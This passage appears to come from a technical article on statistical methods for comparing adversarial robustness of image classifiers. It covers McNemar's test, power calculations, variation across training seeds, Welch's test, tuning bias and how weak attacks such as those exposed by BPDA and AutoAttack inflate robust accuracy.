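p_normal = 2 * norm.sf(abs(b - c) / np.sqrt(b + c))
p_exact = min(1.0, 2 * binom.cdf(min(b, c), b + c, 0.5))
p_mid = p_exact - binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)   # for b != c
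```

Two checks catch the most likely mistakes. The averages of A and B should match the accuracies the evaluation printed, and both evaluations must have read the images in the same order. If one of them shuffled the test set, the averages are still right but the pairing is meaningless, and d comes out near its value for independent errors. Both evaluations must also use the same attack.

By default, the `mcnemar` function in the statsmodels library runs the exact test, and it applies the continuity correction if the exact test is turned off.

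### How often two networks agree

How much pairing helps depends on d, and measurements on ordinary image classifiers suggest that it helps a lot. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to much later designs. It measured similarity as the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, which is 1 − d. Similarity averaged 0.85 over all 2,145 pairs, while independent errors would have given 0.62. The average d was therefore 15% instead of 38%.

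Much of this agreement comes from images that are easy or hard for every network. All 66 networks classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly, so nearly a third of the test set contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy between any two of them.

On CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues compared 20 random networks from an automated architecture search. Their clean accuracy averaged 96.8%, and two networks disagreed on about 2.5% of the images on average. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 6.2%. In both experiments, the networks disagreed about 40% as often as independent errors would imply, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, even though accuracy differed greatly between the two experiments.

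The ImageNet average includes many pairs whose accuracies differ so much that no significance test is needed. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared pairs of the same 66 networks and measured the share of images that only the less accurate network gets right. This share is c/n in the notation used here, and d equals Δ + 2c/n. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them. The 9% bound limits d to about 18% for two networks of nearly equal accuracy. Such pairs probably have c/n values in the upper part of the observed range, since Mania and Sra found that c/n was larger when the accuracies were closer.

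Language models agree somewhat less. Wang computed paired variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the variance of the difference is typically about p(1−p), half the value for independent errors. The standard error of the gap is then about the same as that of either accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy need a gap of 11 points for significance without pairing and 8 points with it.

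A simple statistical model explains the factor of one half. Suppose each of the two models answers question i correctly with the same probability u_i, and their answers are independent given u_i. They then disagree with probability 2u_i(1−u_i). If u_i follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p, which puts most questions near 0 or 1, this probability averages exactly p(1−p). Wang finds that the distribution fits the data well, except on multiple-choice tests where the models do little better than guessing.

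The figure does not transfer directly to image classifiers. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and in most of Wang's comparisons this randomness contributes more variance than the choice of questions does. The networks on RobustBench are deterministic, so they lack this source of disagreement and their disagreement rate could well be lower.

All these figures are for networks on unperturbed inputs. Comparing robust accuracies requires the share of images on which exactly one of two adversarially trained networks withstands the attack, and published measurements of that share are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest evidence comes from Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, which tests a claim that robust networks for the same task all end up alike. They trained networks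 against ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, and added published networks for the full ImageNet. Two networks with the same training ε predicted the same class for a clean image less often as ε grew.

That result is a reason not to assume that adversarial training makes networks interchangeable, but it does not give a value for d. Klabunde and colleagues compared predicted labels, so if one network calls a cat a dog and another calls it a frog, they count as disagreeing even though both are wrong. The disagreement in labels is therefore at least as large as d. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which leaves more images on which networks can differ. Agreement on clean images also may not match agreement under attack, where each network faces perturbations made specifically for it.

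Nearly all the adversarially trained networks scored higher on the DiffPure subset, which is indirect evidence that their outcomes under attack are positively correlated. The strength of the correlation is an open question, but it would be easy to measure because the networks are free to download and the work requires only computing time.

### The 38-image gap again

RobustBench publishes accuracies but not outcomes for individual images, so d is unknown for the networks at 71.07% and 70.69%. The z-score is 38/√(b + c), which reaches 1.96 only if the networks disagree on at most 374 images (3.7% of the test set). The exact test would require 356 or fewer. The table shows this limit and some other possible values of d.

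| Images on which exactly one network is robust | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 (largest number that gives significance) | 1.96 | 0.049 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.23 | −0.24 to 1.00 |
| 1,650 (40% of the independent number) | 0.94 | 0.35 | −0.42 to 1.18 |
| 2,064 (half of the independent number) | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.51 to 1.27 |
| 4,128 (independent errors) | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.88 to 1.64 |

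If the pair behaved like the ordinary classifiers in the 2019 study, it would be in the third row. The difference would be significant only if the networks disagreed less than a tenth as often as independent errors imply, which means a correlation of about 0.91. That is possible for two networks with such similar architectures and training data, but it is far above the measured averages. So 10,000 images are probably too few to show which network is more robust. Even a significant result would apply only to these two sets of weights, and retraining both networks could reverse the order.

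### Detectable gaps and power

The same calculation can be done in advance, for any test set and any guess at d. The smallest observed gap that is significant at the 5% level is 1.96√(d/n). An evaluator who wants to be fairly sure of a significant result needs a larger true gap than that, because the observed gap will fall below the true one about half the time. If the true gap equals the threshold exactly, the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap δ has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

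$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Each cell of the next table gives the smallest significant gap and then the true gap that the test detects with 80% power, both in percentage points. The last column is for independent errors at 50% accuracy, where d is 50%. At 70% accuracy, its values would be about 8% smaller.

| Test images | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
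| 512 | 1.94 / 2.77 | 2.74 / 3.92 | 3.87 / 5.54 | 6.12 / 8.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.39 / 1.98 | 1.96 / 2.80 | 2.77 / 3.96 | 4.38 / 6.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.62 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 1.25 | 1.24 / 1.77 | 1.96 / 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 1.25 | 1.39 / 1.98 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.89 |

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, a gap of 0.62 points is significant if the networks disagree on 10% of the images. If their errors were independent, the gap would have to be 1.39 points. Saving each network's outcome on each image allows the paired comparison, which in this case gives the same precision as an unpaired comparison on 50,000 images, five times as many.

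Solving the formula for n gives the number of images needed to detect a given gap:

$$n=\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

Miller derives a more general version with extra terms for models that answer at random. He uses it in an example where detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and argues from this that new language-model tests should have at least 1,000. The example repeats the error mentioned above. The corrected number is 727, which hardly affects his advice.

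Comparisons of adversarial-training methods need more images because the gaps are smaller. If the true difference between the two RobustBench networks is 0.38 points and d is 10%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 54,000 images, more than five times the CIFAR-10 test set. The existing 10,000 images give a power of 22%. Testing the networks on separate images would take about 224,000 per network for 80% power.

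Low power also tends to make significant results overstate the true gap. With 10,000 images and d = 10%, no gap below 0.62 points is significant. If the true gap is 0.38 points, every significant result in A's favour must therefore overstate it by more than 60%. Readers who see only the significant comparisons will overestimate how much each new network improves on the last.

### What published accuracies can settle

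The two accuracies alone barely constrain d. For the pair at 71.07% and 70.69%, d could be as low as 0.38%, if A is robust on every image where B is, plus 38 more, or as high as 58.24%, if the two never fail on the same image. The z-score would be 6.2 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, though neither extreme is realistic.

A reader with nothing but the accuracies can still use the unpaired test, as long as the result is read in one direction only. Every measurement described above found networks agreeing more often than independent errors would imply. If that also holds under attack, the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one, and a gap that is significant in the unpaired test would be significant in the paired test too. A gap that fails the unpaired test remains undecided. (Looking for overlap between the two error bars is stricter still and misses even more real differences.)

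Most differences between adjacent networks on a leaderboard are too small to be significant. RobustBench lists 74 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy above 50%, so there are 73 gaps between neighbours in the ranking. In the unpaired test, only one gap is significant, the drop from 73.10% in second place to 71.59% in third. A paired test would find 11 significant gaps if every pair of neighbours disagreed on 10% of the images.

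One more published number per pair would remove the uncertainty. As the appendix by Mania and colleagues sets out, two accuracies and the similarity determine all four joint probabilities of success and failure. In terms of counts,

$$b=\frac{n(d+\Delta)}{2},\qquad c=\frac{n(d-\Delta)}{2}$$

so anyone who knows d can run every version of McNemar's test without access to the networks.

### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

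Papers sometimes describe a method as "on par" with another because the difference was not significant, but a real difference can easily go undetected on a small test set. On 512 images with d = 20%, a true difference of 3 points fails to reach significance about two times out of three.

No finite test set can show that two accuracies are exactly equal, but one can show that they are close. In an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least m in one direction or the other, and the evaluator has to reject both possibilities, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This comes to the same thing as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap,

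$$\Delta\pm1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}$$

lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests uses only one tail. The margin has to come before the data, since any two networks are equivalent for someone who chooses it afterwards.

Whether the two RobustBench networks are equivalent within a margin of one point again depends on d. With 1,000 disagreements, the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.90 points, so they would be equivalent. With 1,650, it runs from −0.29 to 1.05 points, so the data would show neither a difference nor equivalence. This outcome is common with 10,000 images and is worth reporting as inconclusive.

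At d = 10%, the CIFAR-10 test set is too small to establish equivalence within half a point. The interval extends 0.52 points to either side of the observed gap, so it would extend past the margin even if both networks had the same score. An evaluator would need about 34,000 images for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within this margin when the true gap is zero.

A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough for the two networks to count as equivalent. If they disagreed on only 200 images, with A correct on 119 and B on 81, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.10 to 0.66 points. A would then be significantly more robust than B, but by less than the one-point margin.

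## Comparing two training methods across repeated runs

A significant paired test between two checkpoints is not enough to conclude that their training methods differ, because another run of either method would have produced a different network.

Suppose two research groups unknowingly use the same method, and the true robust accuracy of its networks has a standard deviation of 0.3 points from run to run. Each group trains one network, and the two networks disagree on 10% of 10,000 test images. McNemar's test will then give a significant result in about 24% of such comparisons, not 5%. A larger test set raises this rate, to about 88% with a million images. These results are mostly correct about the networks, which do differ in accuracy, and are false alarms only when read as evidence that the methods differ.

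### The image part and the run part

Suppose a researcher trains a method K times, tests all K networks on the same n images and averages their robust accuracies. For image i, let u_i be the probability that a new run gives a network that is robust on that image. It might be 0.99 for a clear photograph of a truck and 0.1 for a blurred cat. The variance of the average then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_i)}{n}+\frac{s^2}{K}$$

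Here s² is the variance between runs on a fixed set of images, and s is the number papers usually print after a "±" when they repeat training. The first term, the image part, shrinks with more images, and the second, the run part, shrinks with more runs. This is the law of total variance, which Wang likewise uses to separate the noise in a language model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions.

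Miller's formula for a random defence, such as DiffPure, looks similar, but there the randomness affects each image separately and averages out over a large test set. A training run affects all images at once, since a run that happens to find good weights does better on many of them. The run variance therefore has a component that no number of images can remove:

$$s^2\approx\sigma^2+\frac{d}{2n}$$

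σ² is the variance of the true robust accuracy R(f) between runs, and d is now the average disagreement rate between two runs of the same method. (The outcome on image i has variance u_i(1−u_i) over runs, and two runs disagree on it with probability 2u_i(1−u_i), hence the d/2.) Even if every run gave an equally robust network, the scores would still vary, because each network would fail on a somewhat different set of borderline images. With d = 10% and 10,000 images, s would be 0.22 points when σ is zero.

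### What a standard deviation over seeds leaves out

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) proposes a method for datasets in which some classes have far more training images than others. Cho and colleagues trained a network five times on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has ten times as many training images as its rarest. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the five networks scored 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%. The average is 22.31%, and the reported standard deviation is 0.15 points (0.158 when calculated from the rounded scores). Cho and colleagues conclude that performance is consistent across runs and that chance in training does not explain their improvements.

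The binomial standard error of a 22.31% score on 10,000 images is 0.42 points, more than two and a half times the 0.158-point standard deviation between runs. All five networks were tested on the same images, so the spread between their scores omits the error from the choice of images, as DiffPure's error bar did. In the two-part formula, the run part contributes 0.158/√5, or 0.07 points, to the standard error of the average, while the image part contributes at least 0.38 points no matter how many networks are trained.

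The contrast is greater for the ten rarest classes, which have only 1,000 test images in total. On these images, the five robust accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.11 points, while the binomial standard error is 1.2 points.

The five runs don't show that the networks differ in true robust accuracy. Even if σ were zero, a disagreement rate of 5% would produce a standard deviation of 0.158 points.

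For a comparison of methods, the more serious gap is on the other side of the table. The paper's main results use the first of the five runs, and every rival method has a single score. The closest rival, a general adversarial-training method called AWP, scored 21.85%. If its runs vary as much as those of the new method, the standard error of the gap between one run and an average of K runs is

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}}$$

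or 0.17 points for K = 5. The gap to the five-run average is 0.46 points, which gives a p-value of 0.056 before any allowance for the choice of images. Repeating only the new method can't improve this much, because the square root never falls below 1. Under AutoAttack the lead over AWP is 0.15 points, or 15 images, and the paper gives no standard deviation for that attack.

Chance in training is very unlikely to explain two other differences. RoBal, the best of the three competing methods designed for unbalanced data, scored 19.67%, which is 2.6 points, or about 15 of these standard errors, below the five-run average. The lead on the rarest classes is more than 5 points.

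### How much runs vary in practice

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who may change up to 20 pixels by any amount. They ran four training methods three times each. The average robust accuracies were between 61.2% and 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 points. (The table's caption calls these numbers variances, but the text calls them standard deviations. If the caption is right, the standard deviations are between 0.4 and 0.8.)

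Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. Even with five runs, Cho and colleagues' estimate of 0.158 points has an interval from 0.09 to 0.45. So the figures for the four methods don't show that some are more stable than others. The two papers together suggest a standard deviation of a few tenths of a point, which is the size of many published improvements.

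Studies of ordinary training have used more runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarises two of them. David Picard's 2021 study of ImageNet networks with 50 seeds found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst seed. (A gap of about that size is expected, since the highest and lowest of 50 normally distributed values are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart.) In 2023 Keller Jordan found a correlation of only 3.1% between seeds' accuracy on one set of test images and their accuracy on a second set. In the notation above, σ² was a tiny share of s², so nearly all the variation between runs came from the particular test images, and the seeds that scored highest had not produced better networks.

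The same may not hold for robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests a method for making classifiers robust to noise, blur and other corruptions, using seeds 1 to 8. Accuracy on clean ImageNet ranges from 68.2% to 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images, it ranges from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. That 3.4-point gap between the best and worst seeds is larger than the average gain of 2.5 points over the one baseline run, though the paper calls the variance minimal. Corruptions are not attacks, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they show that clean accuracy can be stable across runs while accuracy on altered images is not.

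### Certified robustness over ten seeds

The most extreme figures come from Le and Cao's own experiment. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within ε changes the network's prediction, on the first 100 test images. They gave it up to five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007 it succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of almost 29 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst network. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because they stopped each training run once its accuracy reached 99.4%.

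Testing on 100 images can't explain this, because if the ten networks were equally robust, the term d/(2n) would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves of 50. The correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was between 96.6% and 98.9% across the three values of ε they tested. Here σ² makes up nearly all of s², the reverse of Jordan's result.

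The results on their second dataset, photographs of Mars with and without frost, are less clear. At most values of ε the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than the testing error that 100 images can produce. The correlation between halves fell as low as 31%. Le and Cao think this suggests that a seed's advantage may not carry over to new data, and they doubt that more test images would help. They are right about MNIST, because σ² doesn't shrink with n. But halves of 50 Mars photographs would produce weak correlations even if the networks really differed by a few points, and a larger test set could show whether the weak correlations come from the small sample or from advantages that don't carry over.

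Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and are reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. They are right to object to the missing intervals, but their comparison is weak because the ten networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to control robustness, while the 11 papers present methods meant to improve it. A certified score also depends on how easy a network is to verify within the time limit. The standard deviations reported for adversarial training are at least 30 times smaller, which would make sense if including the attack in the training loss also reduces how much robust accuracy varies between runs.

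The split into halves is worth copying because it would show whether adversarial training is closer to Jordan's case or to the MNIST one. Anyone who has saved the outcome for each image in each run can do it without further training.

### Testing K runs against K runs

To compare two methods, a researcher trains each one K times, with new seeds for everything that is random in training, and evaluates all the networks on the same images with the same attack. Each run then supplies one number, its robust accuracy. Welch's t-test compares the averages of these numbers without assuming that both methods vary equally:

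$$t=\frac{\bar p_A-\bar p_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/K_A+s_B^2/K_B}}$$

Because the standard deviations come from a few runs, the threshold for significance is higher than 1.96. It depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the estimated variances rest on:

$$\nu=\frac{\left(s_A^2/K_A+s_B^2/K_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/K_A)^2}{K_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/K_B)^2}{K_B-1}}$$

With three runs of each method and a standard deviation of 0.3 points for both, the standard error of the gap is 0.3 × √(2/3), or 0.245 points. With four degrees of freedom, the threshold is 2.78 standard errors, so the gap has to exceed 0.68 points to be statistically significant. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs, and the true gap that the test detects with 80% power.

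| Runs per method | Threshold for t | Smallest significant gap (points) | True gap detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

All the gaps scale with the standard deviation, so at 0.6 points they would be twice as large. Adding a third run per method helps the most, nearly halving the smallest significant gap. The table has no row for a single run per method because one run gives no estimate of the variation between runs.

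Over three runs each, Zhong and colleagues' best slow method averaged 65.5% and their best fast one 63.0%, both with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.012 for this difference. Two versions of the fast method averaged 63.0% and 62.1%, but the p-value for that difference is 0.17, so three runs are too few to choose between them.

Some researchers prefer a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores and doesn't assume they are normally distributed. With three runs per method, this test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks evenly between two methods, so even if all three runs of A beat all three of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. The test needs at least four runs per method, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 2/70, or 0.029.

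Pairing runs by seed number usually doesn't make the comparison more precise either. Unlike two networks tested on the same image, which face the same difficulty, two methods with the same seed only start from the same random numbers and then use them differently. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of an image-recognition system by taking the difference between two variants at each of seeds 0, 1 and 2. One pair of variants averages 85.13% and 85.17%. The paired 95% interval for their difference is ±1.75 points, whereas Welch's test on the same six runs would give ±0.85 points. The paired interval is wider because pairing leaves only two degrees of freedom and because the differences at matching seeds varied more than differences between independent runs would on average.

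### Adding the choice of images

Welch's test on run scores treats the test images as fixed. It therefore shows which method does better on average on those 10,000 images, which leaves out the image part of the error. When two methods find the same images hard, most of the image part cancels, as it does for two networks. To measure what is left, let g_i be the share of A's runs that are robust on image i minus the share of B's runs. A standard error that covers both sources is

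$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{K_B}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g_i)}{n}}$$

This estimate is slightly too large because the borderline images on which runs of the same method disagree add to both s² and the variance of g_i.

If g_i has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the three-run example, the image term is 0.25 points and the standard error rises from 0.245 to 0.35 points. The smallest significant gap rises only from 0.68 to 0.74 points, because the image term is estimated precisely from 10,000 observations, which raises the combined estimate's degrees of freedom from four to about 17.

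A bootstrap that resamples both runs and images does the same job without a formula. Each repetition draws K runs of A and K runs of B with replacement, draws one set of n images for both, and computes the gap:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

A = np.load("method_a.npy")   # shape (runs, images), 1 = robust
B = np.load("method_b.npy")   # same images, same order

welch = ttest_ind(A.mean(axis=1), B.mean(axis=1), equal_var=False)

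rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n = A.shape[1]
gaps = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    runs_a = rng.integers(len(A), size=len(A))
    runs_b = rng.integers(len(B), size=len(B))
    images = rng.integers(n, size=n)       # shared by both methods
    gaps.append(A[runs_a][:, images].mean()
                - B[runs_b][:, images].mean())

interval = np.percentile(gaps, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The bootstrap interval can be much too narrow when there are few runs. Resampling three scores gives on average only two thirds of their true variance, and the percentiles don't reflect how uncertain a variance estimate from three runs is. If variation between runs is the main source of error, the bootstrap interval for three runs per method is a little under 60% as wide as Welch's. The problem is small with ten or more runs, but with fewer, Welch's formula with its degrees of freedom is safer.

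### Unequal tuning

A training method's hyperparameters are the settings its user chooses, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty in the loss. They can affect robust accuracy many times more than the seed does. Zhong and colleagues varied several for their fast method. One controls how slowly the training labels follow the network's own past predictions. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 increased robust accuracy from 55.4% to 60.4% and then to 63.0%. The total change of 7.6 points is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. Reducing the weight of the TRADES penalty from 6 to 1 lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points.

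Other differences in the same experiments are too small to interpret. Switching from fixed to softened labels when generating the training attacks raised the score from 62.6% to 63.0%, which the paper describes as slightly better. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so a 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

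Running more seeds can't correct for bad settings. If researchers tune their own method carefully but run a rival with settings chosen for another network or dataset, the rival's average over many runs will converge on a value below what it could achieve with better settings. The difference may then be highly significant in a t-test even though it comes from the tuning. This bias usually favours the new method, since its inventors know it best and have the most reason to work on it. In one of their comparisons, Zhong and colleagues guard against this by searching for good settings for the rival methods.

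The measured difference also depends on choices that belong to neither method, such as how the training images are altered. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, a rival method called AT-BSL scores 18.04% under PGD with the standard treatment of training images and 22.78% with AutoAugment, which alters the images in more varied ways. The new method scores 22.42% without AutoAugment and 24.60% with it. Using AutoAugment for only one method would therefore have either exaggerated the new method's lead or put AT-BSL slightly ahead.

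Cho and colleagues' method first trains a second network as a teacher, so they also checked whether the extra training explains its lead. They increased the training of three competing methods from 100 to 200 passes through the data. One gained 0.03 points and the others lost 0.9 and 1.7, so extra training time does not explain the lead.

A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for each method and chooses among them on validation images, which are separate from the test set. The most thorough design repeats the whole search in every run, so that s includes the chance variation from the search. Few groups have the resources to do that for adversarial training. Tuning each method once and repeating only the training with the chosen settings takes less computation, but the result applies only to those settings.

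### Seeds that vary only the evaluation

"Ten random seeds" can mean ten trained networks or one network attacked ten times. If the claim is about a training method, attacking one network ten times is false replication, because all ten scores share the chance effects of a single training run.

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, compare their training method with two others, using a rank test over ten seeds. Under ℓ2 perturbations their network averages 76.35% robust accuracy, against 74.43% for one rival (p = 0.0001) and 76.34% for the other (p = 0.59). Under ℓ∞ perturbations both rivals are about 2 points ahead (p = 0.0002 each). But each rival is a single checkpoint from RobustBench with fixed weights, so a new seed can change only the attack. It is unclear from the paper whether they retrained their own network for each seed.

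A rank-sum test on repeated attacks against two checkpoints measures only whether their scores differ by more than the attack's randomness. With ten scores per checkpoint, the usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.0002 when every score of one checkpoint beats every score of the other, whether the gap is 2 points or 0.1. AutoAttack's random choices shift a score by about 0.02 points, so a gap of 0.1 points, or ten images out of 10,000, would almost always separate the two sets of scores completely. McNemar's test would give the same gap a p-value of 0.75 if the checkpoints disagreed on 10% of the images.

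If a deterministic network's clean accuracy is identical for every seed, only the attack varied. Clean accuracy ranges from 46.01% to 46.59% across the five runs by Cho and colleagues, so these were five different networks.

Repeated runs can also fail to be fully independent. If all K runs start from one pretrained network or learn from one teacher, the spread between them omits the variation that retraining that network or teacher would add.

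Repeating only the attack is the right design when the claim is about the attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs a new attack with three seeds on eleven fixed networks. The standard deviation of accuracy is at most 1.2 points for a single network and 0.3 points for the average over all eleven. An attack with that much randomness can vary more between seeds than adversarial training does between runs, so a comparison of training methods that uses such an attack should repeat both the training and the attack on each network.

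## Errors that a larger test set does not remove

Evaluators count an image as robust when their attacks fail on it, so a weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. More test images or training runs cannot correct this.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the average loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of a network's expected loss, but the average loss under an attack is biased downwards because the attack can at best match the worst allowed perturbation. They call the shortfall the network's "obscurity" to that attack.

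The same holds for accuracy. Let β be the share of test images on which a successful perturbation exists but the attack misses it. The error of the measured score then has two parts:

$$\hat R_{\text{attack}}-R=\beta+(\hat R-R)$$

The sampling error, R̂ − R, averages zero and shrinks as n grows. β is never negative and stays about the same however many images the evaluator attacks, so a larger test set narrows the interval around a value that is too high. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 60% and the attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for another 2% of the images, so β is 2%. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value about 85% of the time with 512 images, 74% with 1,000 and less than 2% with 10,000.

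In a comparison of two networks, the observed gap is the true gap plus β_A − β_B plus sampling error. The biases cancel if the same attack misses the same number of images on both networks, but not if one network contains something that hinders the attack.

### The MeanSparse reversal

*MeanSparse* (2024) takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operator before every activation function (the non-linear step in each layer). The operator blocks small deviations of a feature from its average over the training set and lets larger ones through.

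The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. With the MeanSparse operator added, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, or 157 more images classified correctly. The unpaired z-score is 2.55 and the p-value is 0.011. The paired test would probably give a clearer result, because the two networks share their weights and may disagree on few images. If they disagreed on 500, for example, the paired z-score would be 7.0.

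A stronger attack then cut the score to 73.10%. A gradient attack works backwards through the network to calculate how each pixel affects the loss. Where the operator blocks a variation, its derivative is zero, so the attack gets no information through that feature. The stronger attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which leaves the network unchanged for classification but replaces the operator with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. This caused the network to misclassify another 218 images, a drop in accuracy of about five times the standard error of the original score.

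The network with the operator is now 61 images behind the one without it. That difference is not significant in the unpaired test, and it would be significant in a paired test only if the networks disagreed on at most 968 images. RobustBench shows the same reversal for a second CIFAR-10 network and in its CIFAR-100 table.

| Base network | Base score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA added | Unpaired z before | Unpaired z after |
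|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.55 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 1.58 | −3.29 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 3.02 | −0.59 |

The extra attack is not unfair to MeanSparse. The base networks have no such operator, so AutoAttack's ordinary gradients already work on them.

Two other CIFAR-10 entries fell further. SODEF, a defence from 2021, adds a component that solves a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, against 66.56% for the network it extends. A transfer attack, which computes perturbations on the underlying network and then tries them on the defended one, helped to lower SODEF's score to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the underlying network's. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* reported 52.4% for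 its network, which scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack, the one AutoAttack component that uses no gradients.

The scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up much better. For 11 entries in the CIFAR-10 table, the inventors combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted, and the scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. On such networks, AutoAttack therefore seems to miss little that other known attacks would find, although an attack nobody has tried yet might find more.

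### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because ordinary PGD often fails, mainly because its step size is fixed and its usual loss can leave it without a usable gradient. The first two of AutoAttack's four attacks therefore use Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset checkpoints. It halves the step and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Each run has 100 iterations.

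The first attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If p_y is extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack stops. This can happen merely because the class scores are large, since multiplying them all by a constant can push p_y towards 1 without changing any prediction. On the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, the first attack only reduced accuracy from 81.30% (clean) to 79.67% (robust).

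The second attack lowered it to 41.16%. It uses the difference of logits ratio. Write s_y for the score of the correct class, s_t for the score of a wrong class t that the attack aims at, and s_(1), s_(3) and s_(4) for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss is

$$-\frac{s_y-s_t}{s_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}\right)}$$

Multiplying every score by a constant does not change this ratio. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but nine of 999 on ImageNet.

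FAB runs third. It targets nine classes in the same way and succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within ε. Square Attack runs last and tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries.

Each of the four attacks fails badly on some network. On its worst network, the cross-entropy attack gave a robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the other attacks did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the ratio-loss attack.

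Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published networks with AutoAttack. For 49 deterministic networks, they could compare the robust accuracy they measured with the originally reported value, and theirs was lower in all but one case. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

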